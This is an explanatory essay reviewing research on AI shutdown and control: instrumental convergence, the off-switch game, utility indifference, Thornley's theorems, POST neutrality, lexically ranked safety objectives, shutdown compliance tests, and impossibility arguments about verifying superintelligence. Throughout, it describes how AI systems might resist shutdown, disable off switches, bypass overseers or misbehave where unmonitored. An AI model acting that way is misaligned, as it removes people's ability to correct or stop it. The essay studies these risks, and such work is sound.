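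In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), a blogger who has long written about AI risk, defends the companies' sincerity by pointing out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before devoting himself to warning about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

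Alexander also shows that Amodei held his views before he had a company to protect. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried that companies would neglect safety in an arms race, and hoped to get them to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI developers. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win.

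This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about the industry, since Hedley's story suggests that Brockman, who now proposes common limits, came to the idea later. He may have changed his mind for a good reason, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But a sincerely proposed rule can still be unfair, because even an honest executive is likely to notice the dangers of a competitor's product sooner than those of his own, and to favour safeguards that his company already knows how to build.

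The race models explain why either sincere fear or commercial interest can lead a company to call for common rules. In Gan's model, a common rule raises the companies' joint payoff even without keeping anyone out or raising prices.

A proposal's details are more informative than the motives behind it. Amodei would exempt smaller companies. OpenAI's *ai progress and recommendations* calls for minimal new burdens for most developers and for open-source models at about today's level of capability. That would protect many potential competitors from the costs that Stigler's theory predicts. But OpenAI also opposes separate rules in fifty states, which would be expensive for OpenAI itself.

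Each proposal would also affect the leading companies differently. An expensive licence favours companies that are already rich. A waiting period of equal length for everyone roughly preserves the existing order, so it suits whoever is ahead. A ceiling on capability stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want. But if only the largest companies can afford to prove that their models are safe enough to go beyond the ceiling, it becomes another barrier to entry.

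## Whether a capable system would accept being switched off

A company with every reason to be careful can install an off switch, but the switch helps only if the system does not disable it. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, quotes him and asks whether a machine would have any reason to prevent people from switching it off. Some had argued that it would not, unless somebody programmed it to value its own survival.

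A system's goals affect whether people can switch it off only if the system can find out that people might stop it and can do something about it. Many systems do not meet these conditions. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about its off switch and no means of interfering with it.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a machine could resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

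Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 100 points to a robot, and there is a 5% chance somebody will switch the robot off on the way. Leaving the switch alone is worth 95 points on average, and disabling it is worth 100. The calculation would be the same if the robot's job were sweeping floors. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.

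Words such as "prefer" and "want" describe only behaviour here. A system prefers one outcome to another if it would reliably choose the first, whatever goes on inside the system.

The coffee robot has a single goal, but present AI models are not that simple. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a system may have many goals, some of which conflict with survival. If the robot also lost 10 points for disobeying a person, disabling the switch to gain 5 points would leave it worse off. Thorstad adds that arguments about human extinction need a stronger premise than ordinary self-preservation, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a system might have.

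Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a formal reason to expect trained systems to resist shutdown. Many different sets of goals fit a system's behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. They assume that all of these sets are equally likely, and consider a new situation in which the system can either shut down or move on to other states that it can revisit indefinitely. For any set of goals that favours shutdown, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of those other states produces a set that fits the training just as well but favours carrying on, provided the system gives enough weight to the future. With ten such states, shutdown is the best choice for at most one set of goals in eleven.

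Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets of goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave by counting the goals that would favour some behaviour.

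These objections are persuasive against the instrumental argument as a prediction, but it is better understood as describing a pressure that training has to overcome. That pressure varies with the system's task. A chatbot that answers one question gains nothing by staying on afterwards, while an agent whose developer has rewarded it for finishing week-long tasks has more reason to stay on, like the coffee robot.

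### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for a kind of system that would have a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to either approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

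Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. The person knows which is true and always decides correctly.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (90%) | If the action is harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, if the person judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of the action's expected benefit (here 0.9 × 10 = 9) and its expected harm (0.1 × 20 = 2), so the off switch is worth 2 points to the robot.

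Real people make mistakes. If the person misjudges the action at a rate *e*, a good action goes ahead only 1 − *e* of the time, and a harmful one slips through *e* of the time. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This is more than the 7 points from acting at once only when *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. The limit depends heavily on how sure the robot is.

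| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 − 15*e* | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

If the person's judgment is worse than that, the robot switches itself off in the 50% row and bypasses the person in the other rows. A robot with no doubt would defer only to someone who never made a mistake.

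Whether the system defers in this game therefore depends on its own uncertainty and the person's competence. Sometimes it should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. If a robot's confidence is justified, the person loses little when it goes ahead, but a robot that is 99% sure and wrong is dangerous.

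Over-cautious supervision can undermine a robot's deference in cases where careless supervision would not. If the robot is 90% confident that its action is good, a person who approves everything gives it no reason to bypass them, because deferring and acting both yield 7. Deferring to a person who catches every harmful action but also blocks a quarter of the good ones yields only 6.75, so the robot does better by acting alone.

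Later work has relaxed the game's assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that people err mostly when little is at stake, while Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty, and warns against building AI on models that ignore their own uncertainty. Garber and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a person and a robot who each see only part of the situation. Even a perfectly rational person may then block a good action because they lack a fact the robot has, so the robot has a new reason to bypass them. Telling the person more can even make the robot less willing to wait for their decision.

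Both conditions for deference may become harder to meet as systems improve. A more capable system may have better grounds for confidence, and a person is more likely to misjudge a plan they cannot follow. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a similar problem for political institutions. A legislature can delegate power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank and take the power back. A far more capable AI would understand its overseers better than they understood it.

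The game also has a more basic limitation: it assumes the robot already wants what is best for the person. A robot that values only paperclips learns nothing about paperclips from a person's decision to stop it, so it has no reason to let the person decide. Developers would have to solve part of the alignment problem before the game's logic could help them.

### Why a bonus for shutting down fails

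Another approach is to make shutdown acceptable to a system whatever its goals are. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out what this would require in a 2015 paper that framed corrigibility as a technical problem. Thorstad lists four conditions: a corrigible system must accept correction and shutdown, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

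Soares and his co-authors tried to meet these conditions by adjusting the system's utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. The adjusted system was supposed to allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before.

Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 points to a robot, and its designers add a bonus for being switched off. If the bonus is 9, the robot has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. If the bonus is 11, it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming the people nearby. Only a bonus of exactly 10 removes both reasons, and if the robot then finds a slightly better way of doing the job, worth 10.1, it again has a reason to stay on.

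Armstrong proposed a correction that changes with the value of the job, so that the robot is always exactly indifferent to shutdown. But an indifferent robot has no reason to repair a broken switch or to make sure that its successors have one, so the last two conditions remain unmet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the 2015 approach can, at best, make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

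*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that designers could add to any utility-maximising agent. In Holtman's model, the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, and he proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The proof does not cover environments with forces strong enough to break the safety features. Unlike Holtman's agents, frontier models also have no explicit utility function to attach the layer to.

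Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose using the bonus of 11 deliberately, by giving a system the goal of being shut down and making useful work its means of getting there. This reverses the usual danger, because a system that escapes human control can switch itself off. But its designers would have to make honest work an easier route to shutdown than frightening people into switching it off.

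### Thornley's theorems

The difficulty extends beyond one formula. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about any system whose choices meet certain conditions, most of which seem harmless. The system can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

The first theorem connects preferences to behaviour. Suppose the system thinks at least one step ahead, ranks outcomes consistently, and does not mind tampering with the button for its own sake. It will then try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and try to get it pressed if it prefers the opposite. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

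Thornley then shows that a useful system will usually have such a preference. He imagines a system that can discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. That makes 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. Suppose the system's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run. If a short run with three facts tied with long runs of three and four facts, the two long runs would also tie with each other, but the system prefers four facts to three. So at most six of the 36 pairs can be ties. In the other 30, the system prefers one run to the other, and the shutdown button determines which it gets.

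The third theorem concerns systems that look ahead. Suppose a system can discover five facts today and five tomorrow, and would give up one fact today for two extra tomorrow. It then prefers four today and seven tomorrow to five on each day. If it also prefers five on each day to five today followed by shutdown, it prefers four today and seven tomorrow to five today followed by shutdown. So it would give up a fact today to keep the button from being pressed tomorrow. A more patient system would give up more, and patience is part of what makes a system useful for long tasks.

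Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out the effect of asking a system to shut down. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. A shutdown request also carries information, since a person who urgently asks a system to stop may know that continuing would be disastrous. A system that cares about people's wishes would also mind having ignored them, so the theorem's condition about tampering would not hold.

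Thornley considered training systems to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. He doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because "tampering" is a complicated concept and developers can't yet predict or explain their models' behaviour well. Thorstad answers that a system can be less than perfectly obedient without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe despite an emphatic warning. He may well be right about most systems. But his argument shows only that resistance is less likely, and someone deciding whether to run a dangerous system needs stronger assurance than that.

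### A system without a preference for longer runs

Thornley's own solution is to give up complete preferences. A person may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after learning that the law job pays $100 a year more. If the two careers had been tied, the extra pay would have broken the tie. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training systems to lack a preference in this way between any two runs of different lengths, while keeping ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

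Thornley compares such a system to a customer at an ice cream shop who spins a wheel for a free flavour and has no preference among the flavours. If the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, the customer refuses, because it makes no sense to pay to change the odds among options one doesn't rank. Similarly, a POST system won't give anything up to change the odds between a short run and a long one. He calls this *neutrality*.

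His example is a misaligned system whose only goal is to make paperclips. People want to switch it off early. If it resists them, it makes one fewer paperclip at the start but is much more likely to keep running for a long time.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short run | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a short run | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a long run | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in a long run | 3 | 2 |
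| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A system that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral system compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown yields one paperclip instead of none in a short run, and three instead of two in a long run, so the system allows it. This works even though the system's goal has nothing to do with human welfare, which is the main advantage over the off-switch game.

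The reasoning resembles a well-known fallacy. Suppose a shady character offers to protect a driver's parked car for $10. Whether or not the windscreen is smashed, the driver would rather have kept the $10, but paying is often sensible because it makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley replies that the driver cares whether the windscreen survives, while a neutral system has no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time.

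Neutrality has limits as a safeguard. Thornley's proof covers only situations where the system must give something up to resist shutdown, so a system that could avoid shutdown without giving anything up might do so. Neutrality alone also would not prevent a system from creating other systems that resist shutdown, though exact copies of a neutral system would be neutral too.

In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce neutrality. They gave two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written choices between short and long runs. Each model faced the same choice 32 times, and the reward for picking a length shrank each time the model picked it. A model therefore got the most reward by choosing the best short run about half the time and the best long run the other half.

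The researchers then gave the models 500 problems of a new kind, in which a model could give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. The average probability that Qwen would do so fell from 62% before the training to 30% afterwards, and Llama's fell from 42% to 23%. Giving up points was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the problems before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards.

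That is encouraging, because the training never included a choice about giving up points to delay shutdown. But a neutral system would never make that trade, and these models still gave it a substantial probability. They were also choosing between written options for points, with no real shutdown at stake. And Llama overgeneralized from its training, becoming reluctant to delay shutdown even when a delay would have improved its score at every length of run.

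Neutrality may also make systems less useful. Cullen and colleagues trained simpler agents to collect coins in a grid, where pressing a button lengthened the run. These agents scored 11% and 18% higher on new grids than agents with conventional training, but the score compared each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Thorstad points out that a longer run is often better because it leaves time for more useful work. If a longer run offered a thousand coins instead of one, an agent trained this way would choose the short run half the time. He calls the lost performance a *safety tax*, and doubts that developers should accept it before anyone has shown that resistance to shutdown is a serious danger. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, because in realistic situations they pursue their goals as well as they can for however long they run. Cullen and colleagues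 plan to test that claim.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, builds obedience into the goals themselves. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate objectives, in descending order of importance:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
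4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

The system adds up its scores on the five objectives, but the weights are so unequal that no success at the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. For example, suppose the first objective, waiting, has a weight of 110, and the task has a weight of 1 and scores ranging from −20 to +20. The system scores +1 on the first objective if it waits and −1 if it acts alone, so acting alone lowers its total by 220 points, while the most it could gain on the task is 40. It therefore waits even if it is certain that its action is good and the person is often wrong. In the off-switch game, a system with those beliefs would have bypassed the person.

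Nayebi proves that for a single decision, a system that perfectly maximises this total will always wait for approval, leave the switch working and tell the truth. Thornley's first theorem does not apply to this system, because the theorem assumes that a system does not care about tampering as such, and this one values waiting for its own sake. But Thornley distrusts this approach, since somebody has to instil that value reliably.

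An obedient system can still cause harm if it seeks approval for a harmful plan and a careless person gives it. The system's deference no longer depends on the person's competence, but the outcome still does. Nayebi's proof that people end up better off therefore assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the system off whenever the available information suggests that its action would be worse than doing nothing.

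A real system would learn the five objectives imperfectly. Nayebi's second theorem shows that its chance of failure in a single decision is at most *Cε*, where *ε* is the system's planning error plus four times the largest error in what it has learned, and *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. If the three middle weights in the example are 100, 60 and 50, *C* can be about 0.23. If both errors are 0.05, the chance of failure is then at most about 6%. If both errors are 1, which is less than 1% of the weight on waiting, the limit rises above 100% and the theorem gives no guarantee.

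The theorem also requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, not just on the average error. Developers can measure average errors by testing, but the largest one may occur in a situation that nobody thought to test. The requirement may therefore be more demanding than Nayebi suggests in describing what remains as an ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering good data.

A third theorem extends the guarantee to systems that act over many steps and create other systems, which must inherit the same five objectives. Its conditions are much harder to meet. Let *γ* be the weight that a system gives to the next step relative to the present one, and *W* the largest total score that the weights allow in one step. Each of Nayebi's safety margins must exceed 2*γW*/(1 − *γ*), but one of them is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of *W*. Both conditions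 can hold only if *γ* is below one-ninth. Such a system would weight a result two steps away less than an eightieth as much as an immediate one, so it could hardly plan. Thornley found that patience makes a system harder to shut down, and Nayebi's proof provides no guarantee for patient systems. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary system that somebody has tampered with will ever break the rules.

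*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the main ideas in this literature. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person whose preferences it does not fully know. Non-Archimedean utilities are rankings like Nayebi's, in which no amount of a less important good makes up for losing a more important one.

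### Training models to accept shutdown

Current practice has the same aim as the theoretical work but relies much less on theory. Developers train models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop, and may add written rules about shutdown. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control much as Europe's Code of Practice does, so the term covers a model that people cannot reliably shut down. The head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has set up a team to build superintelligence that is "subordinate" and "controllable", according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*.

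In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

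The order of priorities is close to Nayebi's, with control at the top and the task at the bottom, but the ranking takes effect differently. Nayebi's system obeys because of the weights in a formula, and anyone can check from the formula that obedience comes first. A model trained on a written code learns from examples and feedback, and nobody can read off how much weight it will give obedience when a valuable task is nearly finished. However, developers can apply a written code to the models they already have.

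The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that if developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, training may produce systems that remain open to human correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that AI systems with widely differing goals have reason to treat a human veto as an obstacle, but it accepts that Christiano's argument is the strongest objection. Its own argument holds only if deference learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

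Shutdown tests on current language models give some support to both views. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of requests to stop, depending on the setting, and that none complied every time. Such tests measure obedience in systems that people could have stopped anyway. The predictions of Christiano's argument and the instrumental one differ mainly for systems that could prevent shutdown, and a developer cannot safely test those predictions by building such a system and trying to switch it off.

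## Whether control can be proved in advance

Proving that people could control a system would be safer than testing it, because they could complete the proof before running the system. Engineers already prove that some programs behave correctly, including ones that schedule trains. But some computer scientists, starting from a mathematical result from 1936, argue that nobody could do the same for a superintelligence.

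### The halting problem

A computer program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will finish, but one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a number below zero never will. It can be hard to tell whether a complicated program will finish, and running it may not settle the question, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

The *halting problem* is to find a single method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the method to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. It then does the opposite, running forever if the program would finish and stopping if the program would run forever.

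Contrary can be given its own text as input. If the checker then predicts that Contrary will finish, Contrary runs forever. If the checker predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary finishes. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. For example, no general method can tell whether a program will ever print the word "fire". The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. Rice's theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a page.

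### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to safety. They imagine a guard that examines every program before it runs and blocks those that would harm people. The guard needs a checker that can predict harm correctly for any program and any input. They prove that no such checker exists:

1. Suppose that it does.
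2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if *T* finishes. Otherwise it never reaches its second instruction.
4. Use the checker on the new program. If the answer is "harmful", *T* finishes, and if the answer is "harmless", *T* runs forever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

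Alfonseca and colleagues connect this proof to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing such a machine. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of them, announced the result under a bolder headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

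The proof shows that no single checker is right about every program. It does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or designing programs to be easy to check. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge makes this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

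One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since illustrated the difference. A *busy beaver* is a tiny program that does the most before stopping of any program its size. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the record holder among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 programs of that size remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved the remaining cases and produced a computer-checked proof that the record cannot be beaten. Each larger size may need new ideas, but this one was settled without a general method.

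### Ways round the theorem

Engineers can restrict a system's design so that they can prove limits on its behavior. Suppose a heating controller may run any program to choose a temperature, but a separate limiter passes on only settings between 15 and 25 degrees, and sends a setting of 20 degrees if the controller doesn't answer within a minute. Nobody has a general method for predicting what the controller will choose, or whether it will ever finish choosing, but it is easy to prove that the heating will never be set above 25 degrees. CSER makes the related point that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

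In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) proposes applying this approach to AI systems of any capability by limiting what they are permitted to do. He simulated agents that make discoveries by testing ideas in a purely digital setting. A highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed slow authorisation. The simulated agents could not hack or talk their way past the authorisation, but somebody would have to prove that a real system couldn't either.

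A time limit also avoids the theorem. Anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for a million steps. But there may be too many possible inputs to test. A program that takes the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A proof can sometimes replace this testing. If a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, a line of algebra shows that the result is always even.

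A checker can also leave some cases undecided and approve a program only when it finds a proof of safety. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules it out, but it blocks some harmless programs too. A checker that blocked everything would be just as safe, so the value of this approach depends on how many useful programs it approves.

Finally, people can accept some errors. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that an approximate checker might have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But an error rate is an average over some collection of programs. A checker that wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million will probably reject a harmful plan chosen at random, but a system that searches through many millions of plans for one that passes may well find a harmful one that does.

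### What the restrictions cost

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions would help with superintelligence, because people want it to solve problems such as epidemics and poverty, which are too broad for existing methods of proof. The heating example works because "at most 25 degrees" is a simple limit. For a system that writes emails or runs a business, no equally simple limit separates harmless actions from harmful ones.

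In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) generalises this doubt, arguing that an AI system cannot be both fully general and certified to stay safe. He accepts that people can, in principle, check one fixed system in one fixed, finite environment, but an AI that rewrites itself may not remain the system they checked. He proves that, for certain ways of rewriting a system, no general method can determine whether the next change will alter its safety. He concludes that a system can be certified to remain safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing, and that it is then no longer general.

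That conclusion does not follow from his theorem, because it is about systems already known to be safe, while the theorem covers every system, including those whose present safety is unknown. In one of his examples, a system counts as safe if it answers every question, and the rewrite deletes all its answers except the first. Anyone who knows that the system answers every question today can tell that it won't after the rewrite.

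The argument can be repaired by imagining a harmless system that stores a program, and whose next version will run that program and then do harm if the program finishes. No general method can tell, for every stored program, whether the next version will do harm. But this applies Alfonseca and colleagues' construction to the system's next version, and like the original it does not rule out a proof about one particular system. The 25-degree limit would still hold if the heating controller rewrote its own program every night, as long as no version could alter the limiter. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes avoids his theorem, but says it reduces the system's capacity to improve itself.

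He also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. If the supervisor is weaker, it can monitor only part of what the first AI does, and the first AI can misbehave where it isn't monitored. If the supervisor is strong enough to follow everything, it is a general AI too and needs its own supervisor. Adding a third or fourth AI still leaves one unsupervised. He applies this argument to several research plans, including *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can tell which is right.

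But a supervisor can demand a proof that an action is safe instead of predicting everything a system might do. Checking a proof is much easier than finding it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. People can also inspect a program of that size, so the chain of supervisors can end there.

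Gumbau Mezquita considers this option and objects that the AI would have to wait for the checker's answer and could not take a safe action if the proof was too long. If it acted while waiting, it would be doing something nobody had verified. How much the delay matters depends on the job. An hour's wait is tolerable when an AI is designing a computer chip but not when it is braking a car. He shows that certainty has drawbacks, but not that they always outweigh the benefit.

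### Yampolskiy's broader case

Roman Yampolskiy argues that full control of AI is impossible, using formal arguments, theorems from other fields and analogies. In one formal argument, someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. Yampolskiy concludes that complete control through direct orders is impossible. He is right that no system can carry out every conceivable order, but a machine does not need to obey contradictory orders for people to control it.

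Another formal argument is that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence, because anyone who could would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Even if this is correct, safety may not require predicting every decision. A chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, but can be sure that a bishop that starts on a white square will never land on a black one.

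Yampolskiy adds impossibility results from about a dozen fields, including Rice's theorem and Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. He also cites a theorem from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Under this theorem, a good regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates, and he infers that people cannot control a mind they cannot model. Each theorem counts against control only if control requires exactly what the theorem rules out. Countries hold workable elections despite Arrow's theorem. The limiter on the heating needs a model of temperature settings but not of the program that chooses them.

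In reply to the point that developers can choose a design that is easy to check, he argues that safety-minded researchers are unlikely to build the first AI with general intelligence. He estimated in 2020 that about 10,000 people attended a leading machine-learning conference and about 100 attended its safety workshop, which suggests a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers will build it first. Even if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance is only about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance that people will have to deal with what is in effect an arbitrary program.

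This calculation depends on who builds AI and what their incentives are, not on a theorem. It is crude, because a few large companies build the most capable models, and their safety staff are not a random sample of conference visitors. Its conclusion may still be close to the truth, because even developers who care about safety train their models on huge amounts of data and choose designs that perform well over designs that are easy to verify.

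The analogies are the weakest part of the case. On the Lex Fridman podcast, whose arguments Koçak and colleagues analysed, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a similar law against software that stays safe, so the comparison illustrates his conclusion but doesn't support it.

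### Perfect safety and second chances

Yampolskiy also said on the podcast that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. Arithmetic supports his concern with the long run. If the chance of a final disaster is 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one is about 90% over a century (0.999¹⁰⁰) and 37% over a thousand years. With any fixed yearly risk, however small, the chance of avoiding disaster falls towards zero over time.

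But the risk can fall over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2%, so the chance of ever having a disaster is at most 2%. A system can therefore be safe in the long run without being perfect from the first day, as long as the risk keeps falling quickly enough.

People accept a low, known risk from bridges and aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people also use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not set off a nuclear war, but doubt that the same practical confidence is justified for superintelligence.

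Yampolskiy replies that there is no second try after a disaster that ends humanity. The history of bridges partly supports him, because engineers learned from bridges that fell. The gradual progress LeCun expects would help only if people survived the early failures and could learn from them.

Irreversibility is a reason to demand a much lower risk, but not zero risk. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths a year on average, even without counting future generations, so people could reasonably insist on a lower risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no second try either, and they went ahead because a well-tested theory showed a wide margin of safety, whereas nobody has a comparable theory for advanced AI.

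Yampolskiy ends his paper by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is much better than doing nothing. This conclusion fits the engineers' view of risk better than it fits his claim that partial safety does not exist.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to give AI safety the kind of theory that bridge builders have. They call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

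- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *specification* states precisely which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

For example, suppose an AI decides how much water to release from a reservoir that holds 100 units and contains 70. According to the world model, at most 10 units flow in each day, and the specification requires that the reservoir not overflow in the next five days. If the AI proposes to release at least 4 units every day, the level rises by at most 6 units a day and reaches at most 100, so the verifier approves the plan. The check does not depend on how the AI arrived at the plan, so this approach can work even if nobody understands the AI.

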